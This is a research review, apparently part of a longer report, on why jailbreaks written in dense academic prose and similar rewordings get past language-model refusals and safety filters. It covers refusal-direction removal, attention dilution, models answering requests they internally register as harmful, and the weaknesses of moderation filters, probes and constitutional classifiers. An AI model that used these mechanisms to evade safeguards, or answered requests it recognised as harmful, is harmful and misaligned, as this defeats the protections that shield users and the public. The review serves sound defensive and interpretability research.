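PAIR is therefore among the best attacks in one study and the most damaging to accuracy in the other. Scoring could explain the conflict, because Souly's judge rates answers on whether they are specific and convincing, and a wrong answer can be both. The tasks also differ, because changing one number ruins a maths problem, while a general request can be reworded somewhat without changing its meaning. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question itself, which should have reduced this problem but may not have removed it.

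Neither study tested requests rewritten in dense academic prose. Souly and colleagues included appeals to authority, expert endorsement and evidence, but these forms of persuasion needn't be complex. InfoFlood's many top scores show that GPT-4 rated its answers as comprehensive, but not that the answers were correct. Souly and colleagues also found that PAIR's scoring instructions, which InfoFlood used, overrated answers by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. InfoFlood's strict cut-off may have reduced that error.

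Dense prose might preserve accuracy better than a cipher because the model doesn't have to decode anything. But PAIR also leaves requests in readable language, and its results are a reason for caution about this explanation. Newer models may lose less accuracy under any of these attacks, as Opus 4.6 did in the Anthropic experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Researchers could measure the loss from academic prose without dangerous material by rewriting ordinary maths problems in that style and checking the answers.

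## What happens inside the model when a request becomes long and technical?

Before a chat model writes its first word, its internal activity already differs between requests it will refuse and requests it will answer. Researchers have used this activity to study three explanations for why jailbreaks work: the model represents the request as safe, harmless text dilutes the refusal signal, or the model detects the harm and answers anyway. Most of their experiments used jailbreaks other than long, technical prompts. InfoFlood did examine dense academic prose, but its result is hard to interpret.

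### The refusal direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. A token's activation can draw on all the tokens before it, so the last token's activation can reflect the whole request. In a chat model, the last few tokens before the reply are fixed markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins.

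Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in these activations that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

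Every combination of layer and marker produces its own r. The team kept the one that controlled refusal best on 64 further instructions while changing the model's other behaviour least. To see how strongly a new request activates this pattern, researchers project the activation of its last token, h, onto the direction:

refusal signal = h · r̂, where r̂ = r / |r|

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (7, 9) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (6, 8), its length is 10, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A request whose last token has the activation (5, 10) gets a signal of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. This is much closer to the harmful average's signal of 11.4 than to the harmless average's 1.4, so the model will probably refuse.

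Researchers can also change the activations while the model runs:

adding the direction: h′ = h + r

removing the direction: h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

In the example, removal turns (5, 10) into (−1.6, 1.2), which has a signal of zero.

Arditi and colleagues tried removing and adding the direction in 13 open chat models. The models normally refused nearly all of the 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests, but with the direction removed they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. With the direction added, they refused harmless requests too. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed most models' scores on three general tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths, but scores on a test of truthfulness fell.

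The method also works on at least one newer kind of model. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), Zhao, Fu and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Removing the direction raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 11% to 91%. Adding the direction cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 94% to 1%.

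These experiments show that the direction controls refusal, but they don't establish what it represents. The harmful instructions differed from the harmless ones in subject matter, and the models refused nearly all of them, so the average difference between the two sets reflects both subject matter and refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead. Other studies, such as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), compare requests the model refused with ones it didn't. A drop in "the refusal signal" can therefore mean slightly different things in different studies.

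### Does the rewritten request look safe?

*InfoFlood* proposes that dense prose cleans the harmful intent out of the model's internal picture of a request. To check this, its developers took activations from the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B for 50 plain harmful requests, 50 InfoFlood requests and 50 safe ones. They compared them using cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The distance between two activations, a and b, is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

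| Groups compared | Average cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Safe and InfoFlood | 0.20 |
| Safe and plain harmful | 0.59 |
| InfoFlood and plain harmful | 0.56 |

InfoFlood requests were much closer to the safe requests than to plain harmful ones. *InfoFlood* doesn't give the safe requests' source, length or register, so it is unclear how much this shows. If the safe requests were long and formal, the similarity may simply reflect style. It would be better evidence that the model treated the dense requests as safe if the safe ones were short everyday questions, because the difference in style should then have made the two groups less similar.

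In *Minionese*, a study of translated requests, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) paired each of 385 harmful AdvBench requests with a harmless version, made by replacing only the harmful phrases. Human reviewers checked that length and sentence structure stayed the same. Similar pairs written in dense prose would let researchers control for style when comparing harmful and harmless requests.

Even with matched controls, the final layer would be a poor place to look for recognition of harm, because the model is about to produce the first word of its reply. Refusals and answers start differently, so the activations should differ too, whether or not the model represents the request as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that jailbreaks in general may resemble harmless requests at the last token only because the model accepts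 both.

InfoFlood succeeded on 96% of the JailbreakBench requests with this same Llama model, so most of its requests should resemble safe ones at that point, regardless of why the attack worked. This objection applies if the developers used the last token's activation. If they averaged over all tokens, vocabulary and length probably influenced the result more.

Nonsense strings found by computer search, like those of Zou and colleagues, can also make harmful requests resemble harmless ones. When Arditi and colleagues added one such string to 128 harmful requests, the refusal signal in a small Qwen model dropped to about the level seen with harmless requests. A random string of the same length left it high. The similarity reported in the InfoFlood paper may therefore have nothing to do with complex language. But this part of Arditi and colleagues' experiment used only one string and one model.

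### Does harmless text dilute the refusal signal?

Refusal dilution is the weakening of the refusal signal as harmless text takes up more of the model's context. The idea depends on attention, which combines information from earlier tokens by giving each one a weight. The weights add up to 1, so a token can gain weight only if others lose some.

If a model spread its attention evenly over a 13-word request, five words that reveal the request's purpose would get 5/13 of the weight, or 38%. If someone expanded the request to 194 words and kept the same five, their share would drop to 2.6%. Real models spread their attention unevenly. They contain many components called attention heads, some of which put most of their weight on particular tokens. A few important words can therefore still have a large effect in a long text, but researchers have to measure whether they do.

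Zhao, Fu and colleagues first gave 100 harmful HarmBench requests to s1-32B, an open model that reasons before answering, and varied how long it reasoned. It complied with 27% of the requests when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. Because the last condition also changed the prompt, the added instruction itself may explain part of the rise from 51% to 80%.

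The team then measured the refusal signal in Qwen3-14B after the model had reasoned about an unrelated harmless problem. They trimmed this reasoning to six lengths, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. For harmful requests, the signal weakened as the reasoning got longer, especially in the later layers. It hardly changed for harmless requests, which suggests that long reasoning doesn't just shift the measurement for every request, although the harmless requests are a limited control because their signal starts low and has less room to fall. A smaller test on gpt-oss-20b showed the same trend less clearly.

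Attention changed too. For each attention head, the researchers calculated

attention ratio = (weight on the harmful request) / (weight on the harmless problem)

Both pieces of text were in the prompt and stayed the same length. As the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the average ratio fell about 17%, from 0.190 to 0.158.

This fall seems closer to distraction than to simple dilution. If the extra reasoning drew attention away from everything in the prompt equally, both weights would shrink by the same proportion and the ratio would stay at 0.190. Instead, the harmful request lost a larger share of its attention than the harmless problem did, perhaps because the model was still working on the problem.

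To test whether these attention heads affect refusal, Zhao, Fu and colleagues picked the 60 whose attention ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning got longer. Switching off heads from this group weakened the refusal signal more than switching off the same number of random heads, which is good evidence that the selected heads contribute to the signal. Those in earlier layers had the larger effect.

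However, in this experiment the team measured only the signal, not whether the model then refused. Switching a head off is also a more drastic change than reducing its attention to the harmful words by about a fifth. The experiment therefore doesn't show that long reasoning produces harmful answers by drawing these heads' attention away from those words.

The results for GPT-5 mini don't support the dilution theory, but they are too weak to refute it. OpenAI lets users set the model's reasoning effort. With 50 harmful requests, the team's attack succeeded on 72% at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. If more reasoning always weakened refusal, high effort should have had the highest rate. But the gap between the highest and lowest rates is only four requests, which could easily be chance. Zhao, Fu and colleagues also point out that the effort setting may not directly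 control the length of the reasoning.

In all of these experiments, the extra text was mostly the model's own reasoning, and none of them tested a long request. Even the shortest reasoning in the Qwen3-14B experiment ran to about 1,000 tokens, while InfoFlood's most successful requests were probably only a few hundred tokens long. Simple dilution also predicts that success rates keep rising as requests get longer, but InfoFlood's did not. This is only modest evidence against dilution, because the longest requests may also have been the hardest.

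Dense prose also differs from adding an unrelated problem to a request, because its extra words stay on the subject. In the kettle example, "calcium carbonate accretions" and "interior surfaces" are more technical terms for talking about limescale. An attention head that responds to the general subject might respond more to the long version, while one that responds to a few familiar words might respond less. Without measuring attention on such requests, it's hard to say which effect would be stronger.

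### Can a model register harm and still answer?

The two explanations so far assume that the model fails to recognise a harmful request, but it could recognise the harm and still not refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues looked for this in the open models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's message and at the last of the markers that follow it.

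Llama 3 8B refused 96% of the AdvBench requests with the markers in place, but only 59% of the same requests without them. The other two models also refused less often without the markers. This suggests that a refusal may not be fully determined until the model has processed the markers, which come after the whole request.

The researchers then looked at the models' mistakes. At the end of the user's message, activations for harmful requests that a model had wrongly answered resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last marker, they resembled those for harmless requests that it had rightly answered. Activations at the first point seemed to depend mainly on whether the request was harmful, and those at the second on whether the model would refuse. The team calculated a harmfulness direction from the first point and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity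 between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 would mean they were identical.

Researchers tested whether pushing a model's activations along the harmfulness direction had a different effect from pushing them along the refusal direction. They gave the models harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and asked whether each could cause harm. The models had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction switched the answers from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answers at "No".

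The different results are good evidence that the two directions are distinct, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's assessment of harm. A refusal might also begin with "No", so pushing toward refusal would favour that word even if the model had started to treat the request as harmful. A version of the test in which "No" meant that the request was harmful might separate the two effects.

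Next, the team measured both signals on requests that had got past refusals. To get a harmfulness score, they compared the activation at the end of the user's message with the average for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones:

harmfulness = average over layers of (similarity to harmful requests − similarity to harmless requests)

A positive score means the request looks more like the harmful ones. The table below gives the share of successful jailbreaks with a positive score.

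| Model | Searched strings of characters | Persuasive rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75% |

Nearly all the requests with added strings still registered as harmful, even though the models answered them. Between a quarter and well over half of the persuasive requests, which were made with Zeng and colleagues' method, looked more like harmless requests. So persuasion sometimes changed how the request registered, and sometimes only stopped the refusal.

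Persuasive rewording is the closer of these two attacks to dense academic prose, because it is also fluent and often gives a reason for the request. Dense prose may therefore also work in different ways on different requests. But persuasive wording needn't be complex, and the study didn't test academic prose. Zhao, Huang and colleagues also note that zero may not be the best cut-off between harmful and harmless, so the exact percentages could change with a different one.

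Training can also make a model comply with requests that it still represents as harmful. When the researchers trained models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, the models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores for those requests hardly changed. Some researchers therefore propose defences that read a model's activations directly.

Translated requests follow a similar pattern. Ifebi and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 8% of harmful requests in widely used languages such as English and Spanish, and with more than 70% in many languages with less training data. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's activations whether a request was harmful. They measured how often it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1.

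The classifier scored at least 0.85 for Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, including where the models often complied. Information about the harm was still there, but Ifebi and colleagues argue that it didn't activate the refusal direction strongly enough to trigger a refusal. This is roughly what mismatched generalisation would look like inside a model if safety training had linked harmfulness to refusal less firmly in Turkish than in English. For Yoruba and Zulu, the score fell close to 0.5 in the later layers, so the model seems to have lost much of the information.

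A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so a high score doesn't prove that the model recognised the harm in any practical sense. Ifebi and colleagues also measured activations at the last marker, where the three models in the earlier study mainly encoded refusal, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports a similar gap between harmfulness and refusal, but its attack leaves the request unchanged, so the result is only weak evidence about rewriting.

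The earlier experiments on research misconduct and the past tense suggest the same thing, since models there seemed to help with some requests that they could recognise as harmful. Competing objectives could explain this, because a model can detect harm and still be more strongly inclined to help.

### Refusal is not a single direction

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) complicate these measurements in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal or similar response in three open models. Some were responses to harmful requests, and others were responses to requests that were incomplete, treated the model as a person, or asked for something it can't do.

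The directions were clearly different. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees), and some pairs were almost at right angles. Directions for safety refusals tended to be closer to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

However, adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, at about the same rate for each direction. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. The researchers traced this to a core of internal features that the different kinds of refusal share, along with others specific to particular topics or styles.

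Safety and non-safety refusals differed more when Joad and colleagues removed a direction. Without the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests largely disappeared, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories. Ifebi and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues, which found that refusal depends on cone-shaped regions with several dimensions rather than a single direction.

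A single direction is still enough to turn refusals up or down, at least in the open models that researchers have tested, but it doesn't capture everything that happens when a model refuses. A long, abstract request might seem incomplete or ambiguous as well as harmful. Its safety signal could then fall while a signal for asking the user to clarify rises, and a study that tracked only one direction would miss the second change.

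### What the explanations predict for dense prose

The three explanations make different predictions about a harmful request rewritten in academic prose:

| Explanation | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal | Effect of adding plain, harmless text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks safe | Falls | Falls | Little |
| Harmless text dilutes the signal | May fall | Falls as the request gets longer | About as large as that of dense prose |
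| The model registers harm but doesn't refuse | Stays high | Falls | No clear prediction |

All three explanations predict a weaker refusal signal, so researchers can't tell them apart by measuring only that signal. More than one can also be partly true. Dilution describes how a signal might weaken, and it could affect the harmfulness signal, the refusal signal or both.

These studies leave most of the predictions untested. *InfoFlood* measured the overall distance between groups of requests, not their harmfulness or refusal signals, and the studies that did measure those signals used other attacks. No team compared dense prose with an equal amount of plain harmless text. *InfoFlood*'s results partly test the prediction about length, and they count somewhat against simple dilution.

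A more direct experiment would use matched pairs like those in *Minionese*, with each request written in both plain and dense prose. Researchers would record the harmfulness signal at the end of the user's message, the refusal signal at the last marker, and whether the model answered. Suppose, on a scale from 0 to 1, a plain harmful request scored 0.9 for harmfulness and its dense version scored 0.8, while the refusal signal dropped from 0.9 to 0.2. The model would then still be representing the request as harmful but not refusing it. If both scores dropped to 0.2, about the level of the dense harmless request, the model would be representing the request as harmless. Adding longer plain versions would show how much of either drop came from length alone.

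Adding the refusal direction back while the model processes a long, technical request would probably make it refuse. That wouldn't show how the request had avoided refusal, because the same change also makes models refuse harmless requests, such as questions about yoga.

Outside researchers can run these tests only on models whose activations they can read, which excludes GPT-4o, where InfoFlood had some of its most striking results. Most of the detailed measurements come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger commercial models with different safety training may handle dense prose differently.

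## Why do separate safety filters miss verbose technical requests?

A safety filter has its own training, so a rewritten request that gets past a chat model's refusal may still set off the filter. When InfoFlood's developers put their dense academic requests through two widely used filters, this rarely happened. One was OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service that scores text for several kinds of harm. The other was Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit built to score online comments for toxicity. *InfoFlood* gives these attack success rates on the JailbreakBench requests:

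| Filter | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 86% | 96% | 75% |
| OpenAI moderation | 93% | 82% | 94% | 73% |
| Perspective API | 96% | 86% | 96% | 75% |

OpenAI's filter lowered the success rate by 2 to 4 percentage points, and Perspective made no difference. (SmoothLLM, a defence that alters the request instead of classifying it, lowered it by 28 to 40 points.)

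Neither filter offered much protection against these requests, but the results don't show that complexity was the reason, because *InfoFlood* doesn't report how many of the original, plain requests the filters would have caught. If OpenAI's filter flagged 80 of 100 plain requests and only 4 of the rewritten ones, the rewriting would have hidden most of the harm. If it flagged only 5 of the plain ones, the rewriting would have made almost no difference. *InfoFlood* also describes checking only the requests, so the same filters might have caught the answers.

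### What the two filters look for

Newspapers and discussion sites use Perspective API to moderate readers' comments. Its *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably make someone leave the conversation. The service also scores text for insults, profanity, threats, sexual content and attacks on someone's identity. A courteous question about how to break into a house contains none of these, so Perspective should give it a low score whether it is 12 words long or 200.

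Researchers may have turned to Perspective out of habit. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity automatically in several fields, including the evaluation of language models. Its last day is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

OpenAI's endpoint is better suited to the task, but InfoFlood's developers may have tested an old version. They describe a filter with 11 categories, such as hate, harassment and violence. In September 2024, OpenAI announced two more for advice on how to commit wrongdoing, one of them specifically for violent wrongdoing (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*). If the test used the 11-category model, a request about hacking or fraud would not have fit any category. The developers may also have used the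 newer model and copied an outdated description.

OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for programmers, lists 13 categories for the current endpoint, which can score a model's answer along with the request. The guide advises programmers to use the scores as signals for their own policy rather than block automatically, partly because a refusal that discusses harmful content can itself be flagged. A low catch rate from this endpoint is therefore weak evidence about the filters that OpenAI runs on its own products.

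### How length can hide a few telling words

Even a filter that looks for the right kind of harm might miss a long request because of how it combines evidence. The following toy example shows the problem. Suppose a filter gives every word a score of 1 if it suggests harm and 0 if it doesn't, then averages the scores. A 12-word request with six telling words gets

6 / 12 = 0.5

If someone expands the request to 240 words and keeps the same six, it gets

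6 / 240 = 0.025

A filter that flags anything above 0.3 would catch the short version and miss the long one, although both contain the same evidence.

The filter could instead flag a text if any single word looks harmful. Extra words then can't hide the telling ones, but each gives the filter another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a harmless word with probability q, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of flagging a harmless text of n words is

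P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If q, the chance of flagging a harmless word, is 0.1%, the filter wrongly flags about 1% of harmless 12-word texts and about 21% of harmless 240-word texts. Developers would have to cut q by a factor of 20 to bring the rate for the longer texts down to about 1%, and the filter would then probably miss more of the words that reveal a harmful request.

Unlike the filters in the toy example, most real classifiers are language models that read words in context, so they can tell killing a computer process from killing a person, and they can give a few important words most of the weight. Their mistakes also tend to cluster in the same texts. A harmless chemistry essay might contain thirty alarming words and a harmless recipe none, so fewer texts would set off a false alarm than the formula predicts. In the toy example, dense prose only surrounds the telling words,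 but real dense prose also replaces some of them. If only two of the six remained after the rewriting, the average would fall to 0.008, and even the filter that checks single words would have fewer to detect.

The same trade-off appears in filters that companies have built. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read the activations of the chat model they protect. A probe scores each token and then combines the scores, and the team compared several ways of combining them on very long prompts.

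| How the probe combines its scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest scores anywhere in the prompt | 0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The second row shows the worst of several probes that used the highest scores. Another of these probes flagged 7.8% of the harmless prompts and missed 0.4% of the attacks. The method in the third row nearly solves the problem. Its short window keeps distant harmless text from diluting the evidence, and averaging within the window keeps one odd token from causing an alarm.

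The harmless prompts, however, averaged more than 900,000 tokens, thousands of times longer than InfoFlood's requests. They were mostly computer code, and the team made the attacks in a similar way by inserting a harmful request into the code. The averaging probe missed only 13.7% of attacks under 10,000 tokens, so length alone is unlikely to cause as many misses at 200 words as it did in the table. A ten-token window also works best when the prompt states the harmful request somewhere in plain words, which dense prose may not do.

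### Attacks missing from the training data

A filter can also miss a long technical attack because its training included few examples of one. This is mismatched generalisation again, in the filter instead of the chat model. Kramár and colleagues found a clear case with a probe that learned which tokens to weight most heavily. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 87.9% of the long attacks. Including long prompts in its training reduced this to 1.3%, with 1.2% of the long harmless prompts wrongly flagged, but made training cost 22 times as much. Examples of a few hundred words would be far cheaper to add.

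The study also tested an unfamiliar style by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short attack as a story that contained the request. A judge model checked that the answers were still harmful. The stories are more like dense prose than the code prompts were, because they change the style of a request without making it enormously long, but they also resemble role-play, which limits the comparison. The table gives the share of attacks that three filters missed. Two of the filters were ordinary Gemini models instructed to classify the prompt.

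| Filter | Plain short attacks | Rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 33.9% |
| Probe with ten-token windows | 8.6% | 42.5% |

All three filters missed at least twice as many attacks after the attacks were rewritten. The probe did worst, although it had handled very long prompts well, so a filter that works on long prompts can still fail when the wording changes.

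More training data can help with gaps like this. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports that 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier model's score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, out of a perfect 1. Those examples paired hateful sentences about groups of people with safe sentences of the same form about objects. A filter for dense technical attacks would need similar pairs of harmful and safe technical requests. If all its long technical examples were harmful, it could learn to flag jargon, which would mostly affect real specialists.

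### A filter weaker than the model it guards

Companies usually want filters to be fast and cheap because they run on every message. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes how the filter therefore has to decide quickly from a fairly shallow analysis, while the chat model can reason at length about what a request means. As a result, the chat model might understand a question in a convoluted paragraph even when the filter does not.

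When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, as the filter, it missed 55.4% of the very long attacks, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1%. On plain short attacks, the smaller model missed 11.4% and the larger one 8.6%, so the smaller model's weakness showed mainly on difficult input.

But a stronger model doesn't always catch more attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable of the three, missed more attacks than Flash in every test. It also wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts, which suggests that it applied a more lenient standard rather than that it understood less. In the experiment with invented alphabets, a filter based on the same model as the chatbot lowered the attack's success rate by only 10 points. A filter that can understand a request must also be trained or instructed to use that understanding.

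Limited language ability is a plausible but untested explanation for why filters miss harmful requests in dense academic prose, though even fairly small language models can usually summarise academic English. Researchers could test this directly by giving filters of different sizes the same harmful requests in plain and dense versions. If small filters lost much more accuracy than large ones on the dense versions, limited ability would probably be part of the cause.

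### Mathematical limits on filtering

The main result of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) concerns filters that read only the request and run much faster than the chat model. The paper proves that, under a standard kind of assumption from cryptography, models can exist for which no such filter can tell certain harmful requests from harmless ones. Roughly, working out what the request means takes a calculation that the model has time to finish and the filter doesn't.

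Ball and colleagues prove a separate result for filters that read the answer, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It applies only where judging whether an answer is harmful is very hard. They point out that a filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise in an answer.

The proofs show that perfect filtering is impossible in general, but they don't show that filters fail on ordinary requests. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their main proof behave in contrived ways, though they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks later. A person can read dense academic prose with some effort, so its meaning isn't hidden in the sense the proofs require. The results therefore give no reason to think a good filter couldn't catch a harmful request written that way.

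### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic has built much stronger filters for a narrower purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters, one that detects requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and one that detects answers that give such help. Both are language models fine-tuned as classifiers.

The training begins with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and block. The rules on chemistry, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers that fit each rule. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples and combine them with known jailbreaks, so that the filters learn to recognise the same content in many forms. They also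 have a model invent new attacks, including long ones. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

This method addresses gaps in the training data. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters generally caught more attacks when trained on more data with more kinds of rewriting. Bigger filters also did better than smaller ones trained on the same data, which supports the idea that weak filters are part of the problem.

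Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most requests in a subject. About 183 of them actively took part, and Anthropic estimates that they spent 4,720 hours in total (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). They had to get answers to ten questions about weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten in even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

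That version was far too strict for normal use, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A later version, trained with rules about chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automatic test on kinds of jailbreaks left out of its training, the filters raised the share of attempts blocked from 14% to 95%. The long human test used the earlier version, which had different rules, so it doesn't show how well the more practical version would have held up.

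In one of the two most successful strategies in the human test, participants reworded harmful questions to seem innocent, sometimes asking for long, technical answers. The other strategy was to obtain very long answers, which were more likely to contain points on the marking list by chance. Sharma and colleagues argue that both strategies mostly exploited the marking, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. This may be right, but it also means that innocent-sounding technical wording got past the filters some of the time.

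### Why checking the answer matters

A person who rewrites a request can choose all of its wording but has much less control over the answer, which has to contain usable information. In the earlier kettle example, the academic version of the question hides its subject fairly well, but a useful answer still has to mention an acid, a kettle and how long to wait. A filter applied to the answer can check for that content without first interpreting the question.

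After each token the model writes, Anthropic's answer filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the model if the estimate passes a cut-off. The timing matters because chatbots normally show their answers as they write them. During the test with 405 participants, a fault let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, and one report that first looked like a universal jailbreak turned out to depend on that fault. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, by contrast, returns its scores only once the whole answer is ready, so a programmer who wants to block harmful answers has to hold every answer back until then.

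Sharma and colleagues measured how much each filter contributed on a sample of prompts from the human test. About 14% succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training. Adding the request filter cut this to 2%, and adding the answer filter as well stopped about three-quarters of the remainder, leaving 0.5%. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of the prompts, because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions to get them through.

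An attacker can respond by asking for the answer in disguise, for example with harmless words in place of the names of chemicals, so Anthropic also trained the request filter to block attempts to set up a code. Disguise can also make the model's answers less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. The model normally got 74.2% of the questions right, but got 32.3% and 49% under the attacks.

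InfoFlood disguises the request but not the answer, so a good filter on answers should have a better chance of catching it than one on requests. GPT-4, as the judge, gave the successful answers its top score, so it could evidently detect the harm in them. But a judge is normally given the original, plain request along with the answer, while a filter gets only the rewritten request. Some harmful answers also look much like a textbook or a security manual, and to catch those, a filter may still need to interpret the request correctly.

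### Reading the whole exchange, and the model's activations

Anthropic's 2026 system was designed partly to catch answers that look harmless on their own. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers had got past the earlier filters by scattering a request across a longer text, or by having the model answer in metaphors that made sense only when read with the question. They therefore replaced the separate request and answer filters with one that reads both together. Later versions reduced the computation needed by running a light check on everything and a stronger one only on suspicious conversations.

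In the final version, the light check is a probe that reads the activations of the chat model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) makes the general case for this approach, arguing that outside filters ignore an information-rich signal in the model they protect. For each token, the probe calculates

score = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and w and b are numbers learned in training. It then takes a running average that gives recent tokens the most weight. As with the ten-token windows, one odd token is unlikely to set it off, and a long harmless opening can't cancel out a harmful passage later. The chat model has already calculated its activations, so the probe costs almost nothing to run.

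If the score is high enough, the system sends the conversation to a separate filter based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

Combining the two worked better than using either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second filter.

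For each version, the researchers recruited people to look for jailbreaks. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
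| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Light filter, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is the clearest result. The evidence for better protection is weaker because testers found so few weaknesses. They found only one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with the three or four expected at the oldest system's rate, so the difference could partly be luck. Still, in about 1,700 hours of testing, no one found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in even half the normal detail.

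Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the difference doesn't come from the new design. They also found that the probe alone flagged more harmless science questions than the outside filters, which could affect people who write technical prompts at work.

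A probe could help against dense prose if the chat model internally represents a request as harmful but answers anyway, as the models in some activation studies did. It would help less if the rewriting also made the model represent the request as safe, although the probe could still flag the answer. Cunningham and colleagues don't report separate results for requests in academic prose, so it's unclear which case is more common.

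### How long the filters hold

Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third Anthropic system in the table, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. Google DeepMind has put probes into its Gemini products, but Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

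The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, though doing so had become much harder for some of them. The institute compared two models released six months apart, using requests about biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known method, which worked on 98% of requests. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new method, which worked on 89%.

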